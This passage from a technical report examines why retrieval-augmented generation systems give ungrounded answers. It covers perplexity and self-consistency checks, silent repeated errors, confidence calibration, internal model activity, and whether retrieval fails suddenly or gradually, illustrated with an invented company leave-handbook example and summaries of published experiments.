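| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 (0.658–0.847) |

An AUROC of 0.200 means that when a supported answer is paired with an unsupported one, the unsupported answer had the lower perplexity, and so looked safer, in about 80% of pairs. Withholding the answers with the highest perplexity would therefore have tended to remove a larger share of the supported answers than of the unsupported ones.

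An example with invented probabilities shows how parametric memory can cause this. Each short answer below has five tokens, and the four tokens other than the number each have a probability of 0.95.

| Passages received | Answer | Probability of the number | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parental-leave page | "You get 16 weeks." | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| New parental-leave page | "You get 20 weeks." (deliberate change) | 0.005 | 3.01 |
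| Sick leave only | "You get 12 weeks." (from memory) | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| New parental-leave page | "Since 1 April 2026, it has been 16 weeks." (every token at 0.80) | 0.80 | 1.25 |

When the right page is present, the false "20" contradicts it, so the model assigns "20" a very low probability and perplexity jumps. When only the sick-leave page is present, nothing contradicts "12", and the model assigns it a fairly high probability because many companies offer 12 weeks. This unsupported answer has a lower perplexity than the supported one in the last row, whose wording was harder to predict.

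When Ansari and Agrahari read the answers, they found that some filled in a missing fact from parametric memory, while others declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question. These refusals also have low perplexity, because words copied from the question are easy to predict. They were labeled unsupported, although they may have been the best available responses. Ansari and Agrahari don't report how many answers were of each kind, so the reversal can't be attributed entirely to confident invention.

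The samples are also small. Only 29 of the Gemma answers and 7 of the Qwen answers were supported, so the AUROC for Qwen depends on comparisons with the same seven answers. Both intervals lie below 0.5, but Ansari and Agrahari singled out these two combinations because they were prone to reversal, so the results don't show how common reversal is. The results with one passage also varied between random samples, and those with more unsupported answers tended to have a lower AUROC (rank correlation of −0.805).

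The labels record only whether the retrieved text supported an answer, so some of the unsupported answers with low perplexity may have been correct facts the model learned in training. Low perplexity was a poor sign of grounding in these two cases, but it might still have been a reasonable sign of truth. There is less reason to expect this for answers about a private handbook that the model never encountered in training.

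Even the good results may overstate performance, because a deliberate change to a supported answer is easier to detect than a natural error. On 875 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported claims, perplexity averaged an AUROC of only 0.584. The four models were scoring text that other models had written, which could explain part of the drop. But Kuleshova and colleagues found similar values using models' own answers from RAGTruth's question-answering part, ranging from 0.46 for Llama 2 13B to 0.64 for Mistral 7B.

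### Why asking again can repeat the error

The formula for a RAG system shows what repeated answers can and can't reveal. Let c* be the bundle of passages that the retriever usually returns for a question, and let ε be the probability that it returns anything else. The sum over bundles then splits into two terms:

p(answer | question) = (1 − ε) × p(answer | question, c*) + ε × p(answer | question, other passages)

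The left side can differ from p(answer | question, c*) by at most ε. If the retriever always returns the same passages, ε is 0 and the second term vanishes. Repeated answers then measure only how consistently the generator answers from c*. More samples would make this measurement more precise, but they wouldn't show whether c* contained the right passages.

Suppose the generator repeats the number on the parental-leave page 98% of the time. The probability that all five answers match the retrieved page is then 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, whether the retriever returns the new page ("16 weeks") or the old one ("12 weeks"). Agreement among the answers is therefore no evidence about which page the retriever found. An operator who thought there was a 30% chance of the old page should still think so after five identical answers.

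If the retriever varied, with each request having a 90% chance of returning the old page and a 10% chance of returning the new one, all five answers would be "12 weeks" only 54% of the time. In most of the other cases, at least one answer would show that the corpus held another number.

Julka calls the failure "retrieval-state lock-in", meaning that the same defective retrieval result recurs in every sample. To show where it arises, he divides the process into three factors:

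p(answer, passages, state | question) = p(state | question) × p(passages | question, state) × p(answer | question, passages, state)

In a system that searches a knowledge graph, a network of entities and their relations, the state is the set of entities and links that the retriever matched to the question. Asking the question again thoroughly samples the answers the generator can give from a retrieved state, but it samples other states only to the extent that retrieval itself varies. The recurring state can be empty, which leaves the generator to rely on what it learned in training, or it can be a consistent set of facts about the wrong subject.

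For example, the system answered the question about the Osireion with "Ramesses II" all five times. The retriever had linked the question to the wrong pharaoh and collected facts connected with him. These facts fitted together well, and every sample received the same evidence. A score for how well the graph connected the question to the answer also indicated low risk, because Ramesses II was linked to the entities in the question.

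The only check that flagged a problem compared the answer with the retrieved passages and classified them as contradicting it. Retrieval led to the wrong pharaoh, but the generator also kept its answer despite receiving text that conflicted with it, so the example is not purely a retrieval failure. In another of Julka's cases, about a football tournament called the Baltic Cup, the passages supported the wrong answer and even this comparison found no problem.

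### How many errors show no disagreement

Julka measured how often GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, repeated the same wrong answer when asked each question five times. The sampling temperature was 1.0, which allows the wording and content to vary. He compared dense retrieval with a retriever that used a knowledge graph but could fall back on dense search. A wrong answer counted as a silent error if all five responses had the same meaning and their embeddings were practically identical.

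| Question set | Dense retrieval: silent share of errors | Knowledge graph: silent share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical, yes/no/maybe) | 84% of 25 | 67% of 27 |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 9% of 11 | 8% of 12 |
| HotpotQA | 59% of 78 | 46% of 94 |
| HotpotQA with a shared corpus | 45% of 58 | 18% of 73 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79% of 61 | 55% of 76 |
| MuSiQue | 51% of 47 | 42% of 57 |
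| **All** | **59% of 280** | **42% of 339** |

With five samples per question, a method that relies only on disagreement therefore misses more than half of the dense system's errors. The rates vary widely, partly because "yes" answers are identical to one another, while clinical explanations usually differ at least in wording.

Dense retrieval returned nearly the same passages each time for the same question, with an average overlap of 0.83 to 1.00 depending on the question set, where 1 means identical. But stable retrieval doesn't always produce silent errors. On RealMedQA, the overlap was 0.95, yet only one of the 11 errors was silent.

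Julka treats these rates as upper limits on how common lock-in is, because five identical wrong answers can have other causes. They can occur by chance: a model that gives its most likely answer 70% of the time will give it five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The model may also have repeated a wrong answer despite receiving good passages, or the question may have been ambiguous and the answer unfairly marked wrong. However, the rates undercount errors with little disagreement, because they include only unanimous answers. Allowing one dissenting answer in five raises the share to 84% for dense retrieval and 69% for the knowledge graph.

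Drawing 20 samples makes chance a much weaker explanation for identical answers. An answer with a probability of 0.7 would appear in all 20 samples less than once in a thousand attempts, and even one with a probability of 0.97 would do so only about half the time. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA with dense retrieval, 68% of the wrong answers were the same in all 20 samples. The rate with five samples was 79%, but on a larger set of questions, so the exact decline is unknown. The model therefore strongly favoured most of these wrong answers, but the check can't show whether the passages or the model's own memory caused the preference.

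For the knowledge-graph system, retrieval records help separate these causes. Of its 141 silent errors, 89 had such a record, and in all 89 the retriever had returned something from the graph. In normal use, therefore, at least 63% of the silent errors did not come from an empty search.

In a stress test, Julka switched off the dense fallback and several other components, so the search often returned nothing. On the clinical questions, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 67.0%, and 48 of the 66 errors were silent. In all 48, retrieval was empty and the model repeated the same wrong answer from memory each time it was asked. The AUROC of a measure based on differences between the answers' embeddings fell from 0.81 to 0.23. As with perplexity, unsupported answers looked safer than answers based on evidence. On the questions for which the search found something, the AUROC was 0.79.

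Julka made retrieval more varied in the stress test by randomising the final choice of passages. This lowered the passages' average overlap from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of silent errors stayed at 24 because the search had returned no passages for any of those 24 questions.

These rates come from one generator, which also judged whether the answers were correct. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with it on 92–99% of the free-text answers, depending on the run. Other models and retrievers could have quite different rates. Varied answers were still a reason for suspicion in normal operation with the knowledge graph, where the embedding-based measure had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81. Julka's rule for accepting answers adds checks on the passages and the graph when the answers agree.

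### When the model states how sure it is

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the gap by sorting N answers into bins according to their stated confidence:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

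Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 75% confidence and gets 65% of them right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured calibration error in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With three passages retrieved from Wikipedia by BM25 or Contriever, the average error was between 0.41 and 0.58. They describe an error above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

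To find the cause, they compared prompts that contained only the correct passage with prompts that added two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranges below cover the three possible positions of the correct passage, with results averaged over four question sets. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Passages received | Llama 3.1 8B: calibration error | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: calibration error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
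|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Plus two irrelevant passages | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.595–0.618 |
| Plus two on-topic passages without the answer | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 | 0.127–0.137 | 0.585–0.607 |
| Plus two passages with a false answer | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 | 0.462–0.509 | 0.479–0.505 |

Adding irrelevant passages raised the average stated confidence. In the handbook example, the model would become surer of the parental-leave rule after reading about the canteen and the car park. Liu and colleagues suggest that models become overconfident simply because they have more text. They did not test this explanation directly, but their finding fits the suggestion by Joren and colleagues that any context may make a model more confident. Calibration worsened only modestly for the DeepSeek model, and on one of the four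 question sets its calibration error barely changed in two of the three positions.

False passages, by contrast, left average confidence about where it was with the correct passage alone, but many more answers were wrong. The calibration error was large because confidence did not fall with accuracy.

The correct passage was present in all of these prompts, so they test what happens when good evidence has bad company. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also removed the correct passage:

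| Passages received, without the correct one | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| On-topic without the answer | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| False answer | 0.777 | 0.416 |

With only irrelevant passages, the model's stated confidence was too far from its accuracy to take at face value, but it separated right from wrong answers slightly better than it did with the correct passage. With false passages, confidence and accuracy differed by about 78 percentage points on average, and wrong answers tended to come with higher confidence than right ones. An outdated handbook page is more like a false passage than an irrelevant one, because it also gives a definite but wrong answer.

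Training can reduce the problem. The paper's method, NOVA, fine-tunes a model on about 2,000 examples in which it judges whether each passage is useful before stating its confidence. The examples follow rules such as ignoring irrelevant passages and relying on memory when passages conflict. This lowered Llama's average calibration error from 0.411 to 0.266 on prompts with artificial noise, and from 0.472 to 0.193 with passages that Contriever retrieved. Llama's accuracy also fell by about five percentage points, although the other three models became slightly more accurate. The rule about conflicts would be risky for a private handbook, because the model's memory may contain no answer or an outdated one.

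Stated confidence can detect some errors that agreement misses. Julka prompted GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probability that each of its saved answers was correct. In the clinical stress test, this probability had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.23 for agreement. The model apparently rated many of its answers from memory as doubtful, even though repeated samples agreed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions often require linking several facts, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.49 with normal retrieval and 0.58 in the stress test. Stated confidence may therefore help with one kind of question and be useless for another, and an operator needs labelled examples to tell which.

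### What happens inside the model

Research on models' internal activity partly explains why some retrieval failures lead to a refusal and others to an answer. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied three models with 17 to 80 billion parameters. For each prompt, they recorded the model's hidden state (the list of numbers each layer computes) at the last token before the answer. They compared relevant documents, "distracting" documents that resembled the question but didn't support the answer, and random documents retrieved for a different question.

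The results for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, show the difference in behaviour:

| Document | Questions it could answer alone: correct / wrong / declined | Questions it could not answer alone: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% / 6.5% / 3.1% | 65.2% / 27.8% / 7.0% |
| Distracting | 8.5% / 29.7% / 61.8% | 0.7% / 25.1% / 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% / 0.7% / 97.6% | 0% / 1.9% / 98.1% |

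Gemma declined to answer almost every time it was given a random document, but it answered wrongly in more than a quarter of cases when the document resembled the question. Missing support therefore makes a model uncertain fairly reliably when the text is obviously unrelated, but less reliably when the text looks relevant. Retrievers select text because it resembles the question, so even when new vocabulary or a crowded corpus causes the search to fail, the passages it returns will usually look relevant.

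The hidden states showed the same pattern. Random documents moved them far from their positions without a document, and larger shifts were associated with more refusals. In Llama 4, prompts with random documents became distinguishable by layer 23. Prompts with relevant documents and prompts with distracting ones remained mixed until about layer 35 and did not fully separate even in the last layer.

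These are only correlations, because Yeh and Li did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers would change. They also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, random documents caused little shift and the models declined to answer less than 20% of the time. After tuning, they declined more than 60% of the time. Much of the tendency to decline therefore seems to come from this training, which could also explain why it differs so much between models.

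They also found that hidden states with a relevant document ended up close to those with no document, and concluded that the later layers favour parametric memory. Their accuracy figures make that conclusion doubtful. Given a relevant document, Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the questions it could not answer alone, so the document clearly had a large effect. Most of the comparison used plots that reduce each hidden state from thousands of numbers to two, which can easily hide the difference between answers.

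*InterpDetect* (2025) summarises earlier work suggesting that ungrounded answers often arise when the model's later layers add too much from memory while its attention gives too little weight to the retrieved text. It also cites evidence of the opposite tendency, in which models rely too heavily on the retrieved text even when their own knowledge would help. Either tendency can produce an answer that shows no sign of doubt.

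Kuleshova and colleagues tested the effect of disabling induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In RAG, these heads help the model repeat a passage accurately. On correct answers with strong copying activity, the researchers disabled the five strongest induction heads by replacing their output with its average value. The correct answer became less likely, and the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose. Disabling five random heads had a smaller effect. This is causal evidence that copying makes the model more confident.

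However, the same copying heads also activate "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which raise entropy. Disabling these neurons lowered entropy. The neurons partly cancel the drop in entropy that the heads cause, so an answer copied correctly from a passage can still look uncertain. When entropy flagged an answer as ungrounded while the copying heads were active, the flag was right in only 8.1% of cases for Qwen3 8B on a set of conversational questions.

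This mechanism explains false alarms on good answers better than it explains missed warnings on bad ones. The wider question is still open, according to two overviews of the field. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) calls it unclear how models resolve conflicts between retrieved text and memory, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes the conditions under which models use or ignore context as "still poorly understood".

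The copying result suggests a simple explanation for the confident answer "12 weeks". Induction heads copy whatever follows the matching text, so they should raise confidence as much on an expired page as on a current one. To test this, researchers would have to disable the heads while a model repeats a false or outdated passage, but Kuleshova and colleagues disabled them only on correct answers.

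## Does the failure come suddenly or gradually?

"Sudden" can mean three things for a RAG system. The answer to a single question can go from right to wrong with nothing in between. Accuracy across many questions can collapse once a shift passes a certain size. Or accuracy can collapse within a short time, such as the week after an update.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. If every question fails in a step, but at a different point from the rest, the average declines smoothly. And a system with no cliff at all can still collapse overnight if the shift itself happens overnight. For an accuracy A and a shift of size s,

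change in A per week = (change in A per unit of s) × (change in s per week)

When the company gives the foreign firm's staff access to the leave assistant, the questions change that same day. A drop in accuracy that week could simply be due to how quickly the questions changed, so it would be little evidence of whether the retriever's accuracy falls sharply once questions differ by more than a certain amount.

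### Why a single question fails in a step

For a single question, the failure is sudden, because the generator either receives the right passage or doesn't. This depends on whether the score gap is positive, where the gap is the right passage's score minus the score of the k-th best other passage. In the handbook example with k = 5, the gap was 0.12 for "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?", so the passage was retrieved, and −0.05 for "How long is baby leave?", so it wasn't. A gap of 0.001 would have been as good as 0.12, while a gap of −0.001 would still have excluded the passage.

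Some queries are close enough to this edge that a small change to the retriever makes retrieval fail. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) took the 1,600 Natural Questions queries for which BM25 found a relevant passage in its top ten. Slightly changing how BM25 counts repeated words left 20 of these queries without a relevant passage in the top ten, and slightly changing its correction for document length did the same to 23. Both changes also brought relevant passages into the top ten for some queries that BM25 had missed before.

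Replacing BM25 altogether with a neural retriever lost 63 to 97 of BM25's 1,600 successful questions, even though overall results improved greatly. With the dense model E5, 1,422 questions gained a relevant passage and 63 lost theirs, raising the number of successful questions from 1,600 to 2,959. Retrieval for those 63 failed as soon as E5 replaced BM25. With only one passage per question, the replacements lost 8.6–37.5% of BM25's successes, depending on the model and dataset. With 50 passages, they lost 0.7–5.8%, although the set of BM25 successes differs at each depth.

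A sudden drop in retrieval quality need not cause a sudden drop in answer accuracy, because another passage or the generator's memory may supply the missing information. When Irankhah and Arif gave the old and new passages to a small Qwen model, it stopped answering correctly on only some of the questions whose evidence had been lost.

### From one question to many

How these steps add up depends on how much the score gaps differ between questions. Suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of questions with a positive gap, and therefore with the right passage in the top k, is

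share retrieved = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift that lowers the average gap from 0.04 to −0.04 then has very different effects:

| Average gap μ | Retrieved if σ = 0.02 | Retrieved if σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 98% | 66% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 58% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.02 | 16% | 42% |
| −0.04 | 2% | 34% |

When the spread is narrow, nearly all the questions cross the edge together, and an operator would call this a collapse. The same shift produces a mild decline when the spread is wide. Near μ = 0, each drop of 0.01 in the average gap moves about 20% of the questions across the edge with the narrow spread and about 4% with the wide one.

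A narrow spread is more likely among similar questions, such as the many ways of asking about parental leave, than across everything staff might ask, so a collapse within one topic can look gradual in the overall figures. If questions about parental leave are 10% of the total and their retrieval rate falls from 98% to 2%, while the rate for other questions stays at 90%, the overall rate drops only from 91% to 81%.

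### Answers that need several passages

Some answers require several passages. If an answer needs three, and the retriever finds each one independently with probability r, the chance of finding all three is r³. This is 0.73 when r is 0.9 and 0.34 when r is 0.7, so a drop of about a fifth in recall more than halves the chance of retrieving all three passages.

The decline is steep but has no threshold. Losing one point of recall lowers success by about 2.4 points at r = 0.9 and 1.5 points at r = 0.7, so the first points lost do the most damage.

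HotpotQA, where each question has two relevant passages, allows a rough check of the formula. In Irankhah and Arif's tests, BM25's top ten results contained at least one of the two passages for 87.6% of questions and both for 32.8%. Adding these shares gives the average number of passages found, 1.20 out of 2, or a recall of 0.60. The formula predicts that both passages would appear for 0.60², or 36%, of questions, close to the actual 33%.

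The formula greatly underestimates the decline when documents resemble one another. *RARE* measured how often the top ten results contained all the evidence for a question as the number of reasoning steps rose from one to four. With a Qwen3 embedding model, this fell from 90.1% to 8.5% on financial documents, whereas the formula gives 0.901⁴, or 66%. On general Wikipedia text, it fell only to 66.4%. *RARE* attributes the difference to near-duplicates that fill the top ten with the same fact. Questions with more steps are probably also harder to match with any single passage, which would lower r. A company with many overlapping policies should therefore expect a steeper decline than the formula predicts.

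### How memory hides failing retrieval

Retrieval can get worse for a long time without much effect on the answers if the generator already knows most of them. Let r be the share of questions for which retrieval succeeds, a the accuracy with the right passages, and m the accuracy from parametric memory alone:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × m

Each lost point of retrieval costs only a − m points of accuracy. In the RAGStress exam, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.4% with clean documents and 86.7% with none, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.6% and 42.3%. If retrieval returned nothing for half the questions, Sonnet 4 would lose about 6 points and Llama about 28. (If it returned false passages instead of nothing, both would lose more.)

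The protection ends when people ask about something the model never learned. Suppose the leave assistant answers 97% of questions correctly with the right passage. From memory alone it answers 85% of questions about public law but only 5% of those about company rules. Its overall accuracy then depends on the mix of questions:

| Retrieval success | 10% of questions about company rules | 50% about company rules |
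|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 92% |
| 60% | 89% | 76% |

While staff mostly ask about public law, accuracy drops by only 6 points even if retrieval succeeds a third less often. If half the questions then concern the new company rules, accuracy immediately falls another 13 points. The same change in questions would have lowered accuracy by only 3 points if retrieval had still been working well. Users see a sudden failure, although the retriever had been getting worse all along.

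Good evidence in the retrieved articles can hide a retrieval failure, just as the model's memory can. In the experiment on web pollution, machine-written articles took over most of the top ten results, but accuracy stayed level because the articles repeated good evidence.

### Crowding and the claim of a phase transition

*The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) argues that dense retrieval does fail suddenly across many questions. It considers a niche topic whose documents lie near those of a popular topic in the embedding space. As the popular documents accumulate, they push the niche ones out of the shortlist, the L candidates that the first search passes on.

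Ashrafi and Roth use the same approximation as the earlier calculation of how extra documents push a passage out of the top five. If each of N popular documents has a probability I of outranking the right passage, N × I of them will do so on average. This average reaches the length of the shortlist at a critical number of documents:

N_c = L / I

The right passage stays on the shortlist if fewer than L documents outrank it. The resulting probabilities show where the cliff comes from:

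| Popular documents | Shortlist of 1 | Shortlist of 5 | Shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of N_c | 61% | 89% | 99.7% |
| N_c | 37% | 44% | 47% |
| 1.5 × N_c | 22% | 13% | 2% |
| 2 × N_c | 14% | 3% | under 0.1% |

With a shortlist of one, the decline is gradual. With a shortlist of 20, the passage is almost certainly included at half the critical number and almost certainly left out at one and a half times that number.

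The table describes a single question, however. Ashrafi and Roth calculate N_c from the niche question with the smallest I, so it marks the point beyond which retrieval fails for every niche question. Questions with a larger I fail earlier. If I ranges from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a shortlist of 20 fails at anywhere from 20,000 to two million documents, depending on the question, and the average declines over that whole range. The theorem proves that enough crowding eventually ruins retrieval for the niche topic, but not that the topic's questions all fail at about the same time.

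The experiments on real data also leave it unclear whether the failure is sudden. In one, Ashrafi and Roth mixed 100 pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora with a growing number of other questions. They describe a collapse beyond 25,000 other questions, with recall@1 falling below 0.6 at about 200,000. A smooth exponential decline from 1 to 0.6 at 200,000 would pass through 0.94 at 25,000, so these figures could also fit a gradual decline with no threshold.

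Recall fell further on film plots, to below 0.2 with about 2,000 rivals. This test checked whether the plot closest to a film noir was another of the 50 noir plots in the collection. With no rivals, it had to be, so the near-perfect starting score doesn't measure the retriever's quality. The same is true of the test on newsgroup posts, which defined the right document as the nearest one in the niche topic.

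Their simulation of a retriever that learns from its users shows a clearer break. It started with 50 noir plots and 500 crime plots, and 98% of the queries concerned crime. After each query, the simulation moved the embeddings of similar documents towards that query. Recall@1 for noir stayed above 0.8 for about 1,500 steps, then fell below 0.1 within another 500. The distance between the two groups shrank steadily throughout, so a gradual change produced a sudden failure. The update rule may have sharpened the break, because it only moved documents whose similarity to the query was above 0.35. This process doesn't occur in systems that leave document embeddings unchanged between index rebuilds.

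A sharp collapse also occurs in a less common design, in which a language model reads the whole collection in its prompt and picks out the relevant documents. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tested such models on 500 to 10,000 documents. Without special modifications, their retrieval collapsed on all three datasets by the time the collection reached 5,000 to 10,000 documents. On MS MARCO with 10,000 documents, one model found the right document for 0.2% of the questions, whether it could name one candidate or five. Restricting its attention to selected blocks of text raised this to 18.8% with one candidate and 47.5% with five, which means that much of the collapse came from the model's design.

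Ordinary retrievers have declined more slowly as their collections grew. Julka calls the loss of recall in his test "large and monotone", but the pool had to grow about 250-fold to cut recall@1 by about 60%. In the test on half a million company documents, BM25 never lost more than nine points between consecutive reported corpus sizes. The file agent in that test lost 20 points in the last step alone, so how suddenly a system fails depends partly on how it searches.

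### How few documents can change an answer

Once a misleading passage reaches the generator, the answer may change very easily. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web passages each. For a random sample of 200 questions, he recorded each model's answer without documents, then added opposing passages until the answer changed, up to a limit of ten.

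| Model | Changed with distinct passages | Average number needed | Changed with paraphrases of one passage | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

An average of 1.27 means that at least 73% of Llama's changes came with the first passage, because any later change took at least two. This is good evidence that single answers can switch abruptly.

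The averages exclude every question on which the model kept its answer through ten opposing passages, about a third of questions when the passages were distinct. The models' initial preferences were also fairly weak. Their average uncertainty before reading anything was equivalent to a preference of roughly 72–78% for one answer, so modest opposing evidence could be enough to change it. A yes/no answer changes abruptly even when the underlying probability moves smoothly from 55% to 45%.

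Mixed evidence made the answers more stable. When a model received the passages collected for a question, which usually included both sides, only 10.4–21.5% of the answers changed. Starting with one passage on each side also raised the number of further passages needed to change an answer. A system that still retrieves the new leave page alongside the old one should therefore fail less abruptly than one that retrieves only the old page.

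Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct passages did, although they usually needed more copies. This matters because staff have pasted the assistant's old answer about leave on team pages. Five rewordings of "12 weeks" are only one piece of evidence, but the models in this study tended to treat repetition as extra support.

### A fall that may only look like a cliff

In RAGStress, Yang and colleagues varied how obvious the errors in the documents were. Accuracy fell steeply at the subtlest level of factual corruption and then barely moved:

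| Model | Clean | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.4% | 51.4% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 74.9% | 73.3% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0% | 30.6% | 29.9% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 28.4% | 25.4% | 27.7% |

With 700 questions per condition, the margin of error is up to 3.7 points either way, so most of the differences between the three levels could be due to chance.

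"Subtle" refers to the style of the error, and the amount of corruption was the same at all three levels. Every retrieved document came from the corrupted set, where the correct answer had been replaced with a wrong one. Going from clean to subtle therefore changed the evidence from entirely right to entirely wrong in one step, so this result doesn't show that a tiny amount of corruption causes a collapse. The instructions for the three levels also asked for different kinds of error rather than more or less of the same kind.

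Making a false statement more obvious gave the models little extra protection. The result doesn't show what happens as the number of false documents rises from one in five to two, then three, an experiment Yang and colleagues list as future work.

### A gradual decline under random noise

In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) put 500 questions about Wikipedia passages to four configurations of a small RAG system. He then varied the damage to retrieval by giving each retrieved passage a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random one. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage came from the right source text.

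| Replacement probability | Hit rate | Hit rate predicted by 0.79 × (1 − probability) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.632 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.553 | 0.442 |

Muthyam calls the decline "gradual rather than abrupt", and within this range it clearly was. But the noise procedure almost guarantees that the hit rate falls smoothly. If only one retrieved passage comes from the right source, its chance of surviving is 1 minus the replacement probability, so the hit rate falls in a straight line as that probability rises. The third column uses this rule, with a starting value of 0.79 chosen to match the first row, and it predicts the other two rows to within 0.01. We therefore learn more from the experiment about how the generator reacts to lost evidence than about how retrieval fails.

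A real shift tends to affect related questions together. Suppose 500 questions are split evenly across ten topics, and each question has a 30% chance of losing the passage that answers it. If the losses are independent, the share of questions affected will usually be within about 2 points of 30%. If whole topics are lost together, each with a 30% chance, the expected share is still 30%, but the standard deviation rises to about 14 points. A single company would then see retrieval fail in jumps, with each lost topic taking away 10% of the questions at once.

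Random replacements are also easier for a generator to ignore than the passages a real shift usually brings in. A passage about an unrelated battle doesn't compete with the right answer the way the old leave page does. The study used FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022, and MiniLM embeddings, so its exact rates don't transfer to current systems. It also doesn't show what happened between no noise and 10%. The noise-free runs in these configurations averaged an F1 of only 0.510 and 0.426 at the two retrieval depths, lower than with 10% noise. This suggests that something other than the noise differed between the two sets of runs.

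Those noise-free runs also include an abrupt failure. With passages of 120 tokens, retrieving five instead of three raised the hit rate from 0.790 to 0.842 but lowered F1 from 0.556 to 0.242. Muthyam suggests that the longer text overloaded the generator or exceeded its limit. The software cut off input after 512 tokens, and the prompt placed the question after the passages, so the cut may have removed the question. With a fixed limit like this, a small increase in text can greatly reduce accuracy, while measuring retrieval alone would show an improvement.

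### When the scoring creates the cliff

Some failures look sudden because of how researchers count successes. In the handbook example, the right passage moved from rank 2 to rank 9. Recall@5 for that question falls from 1 to 0, while the same change lowers nDCG@10, which gives partial credit for lower ranks, from 0.63 to 0.30 and leaves Recall@10 unchanged.

Irankhah and Arif show how much the definition of success can matter. On HotpotQA, replacing BM25 lost 1.9–2.4% of its top-ten successes when one relevant passage was enough, but 12.3–17.3% when both relevant passages were required, even though the rankings were the same. Under the stricter rule, BM25 also appears to jump from no successes with one retrieved passage to 1,874 with five, because retrieving one passage can't satisfy a rule that requires two.

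All-or-nothing scoring is right for questions that need every relevant document. A question that compares two policies, for example, can't be answered with only one of them, and a looser score would hide that failure. But a sudden change in the all-or-nothing score doesn't show that the retriever's behaviour changed suddenly, because a gradual decline in the underlying scores can produce the same jump.

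It is useful to check whether the collapse still appears under a more lenient measure. It did in the test of language models that search their own prompts, where the success rate stayed at 0.2% when five candidates were allowed instead of one. For ordinary retrieval, the score gap is more informative than a count of passes and failures. If the average gap shrinks steadily while recall@k drops sharply, the top-k cutoff caused the sharp drop. Users are still affected, but the operator could have anticipated the drop by tracking the gap.

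### Decline over months

None of these experiments measures failure in calendar time. The LongEval competition comes closer, because its questions and clicks come from live search services. Cancellieri and colleagues report scores for French web search at three dates in 2023, and Wu and Yang report scores for scientific search over three quarters of 2025. The figures below are nDCG@10 scores, with each system's score as a multiple of BM25's in brackets.

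| Test and system | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web: March, May and August 2023** | | | |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |
| Boost for pages users clicked earlier | 0.529 (1.88) | 0.498 (1.70) | 0.374 (1.47) |
| Query expansion, reranking and earlier clicks | 0.546 (1.94) | 0.452 (1.54) | 0.368 (1.45) |
| **Science: March–May, June–August and September–November 2025** | | | |
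| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3 dense retrieval | 0.228 (0.84) | 0.189 (0.80) | 0.125 (0.89) |
| BM25 on full text with time features | 0.285 (1.06) | 0.267 (1.13) | 0.180 (1.29) |

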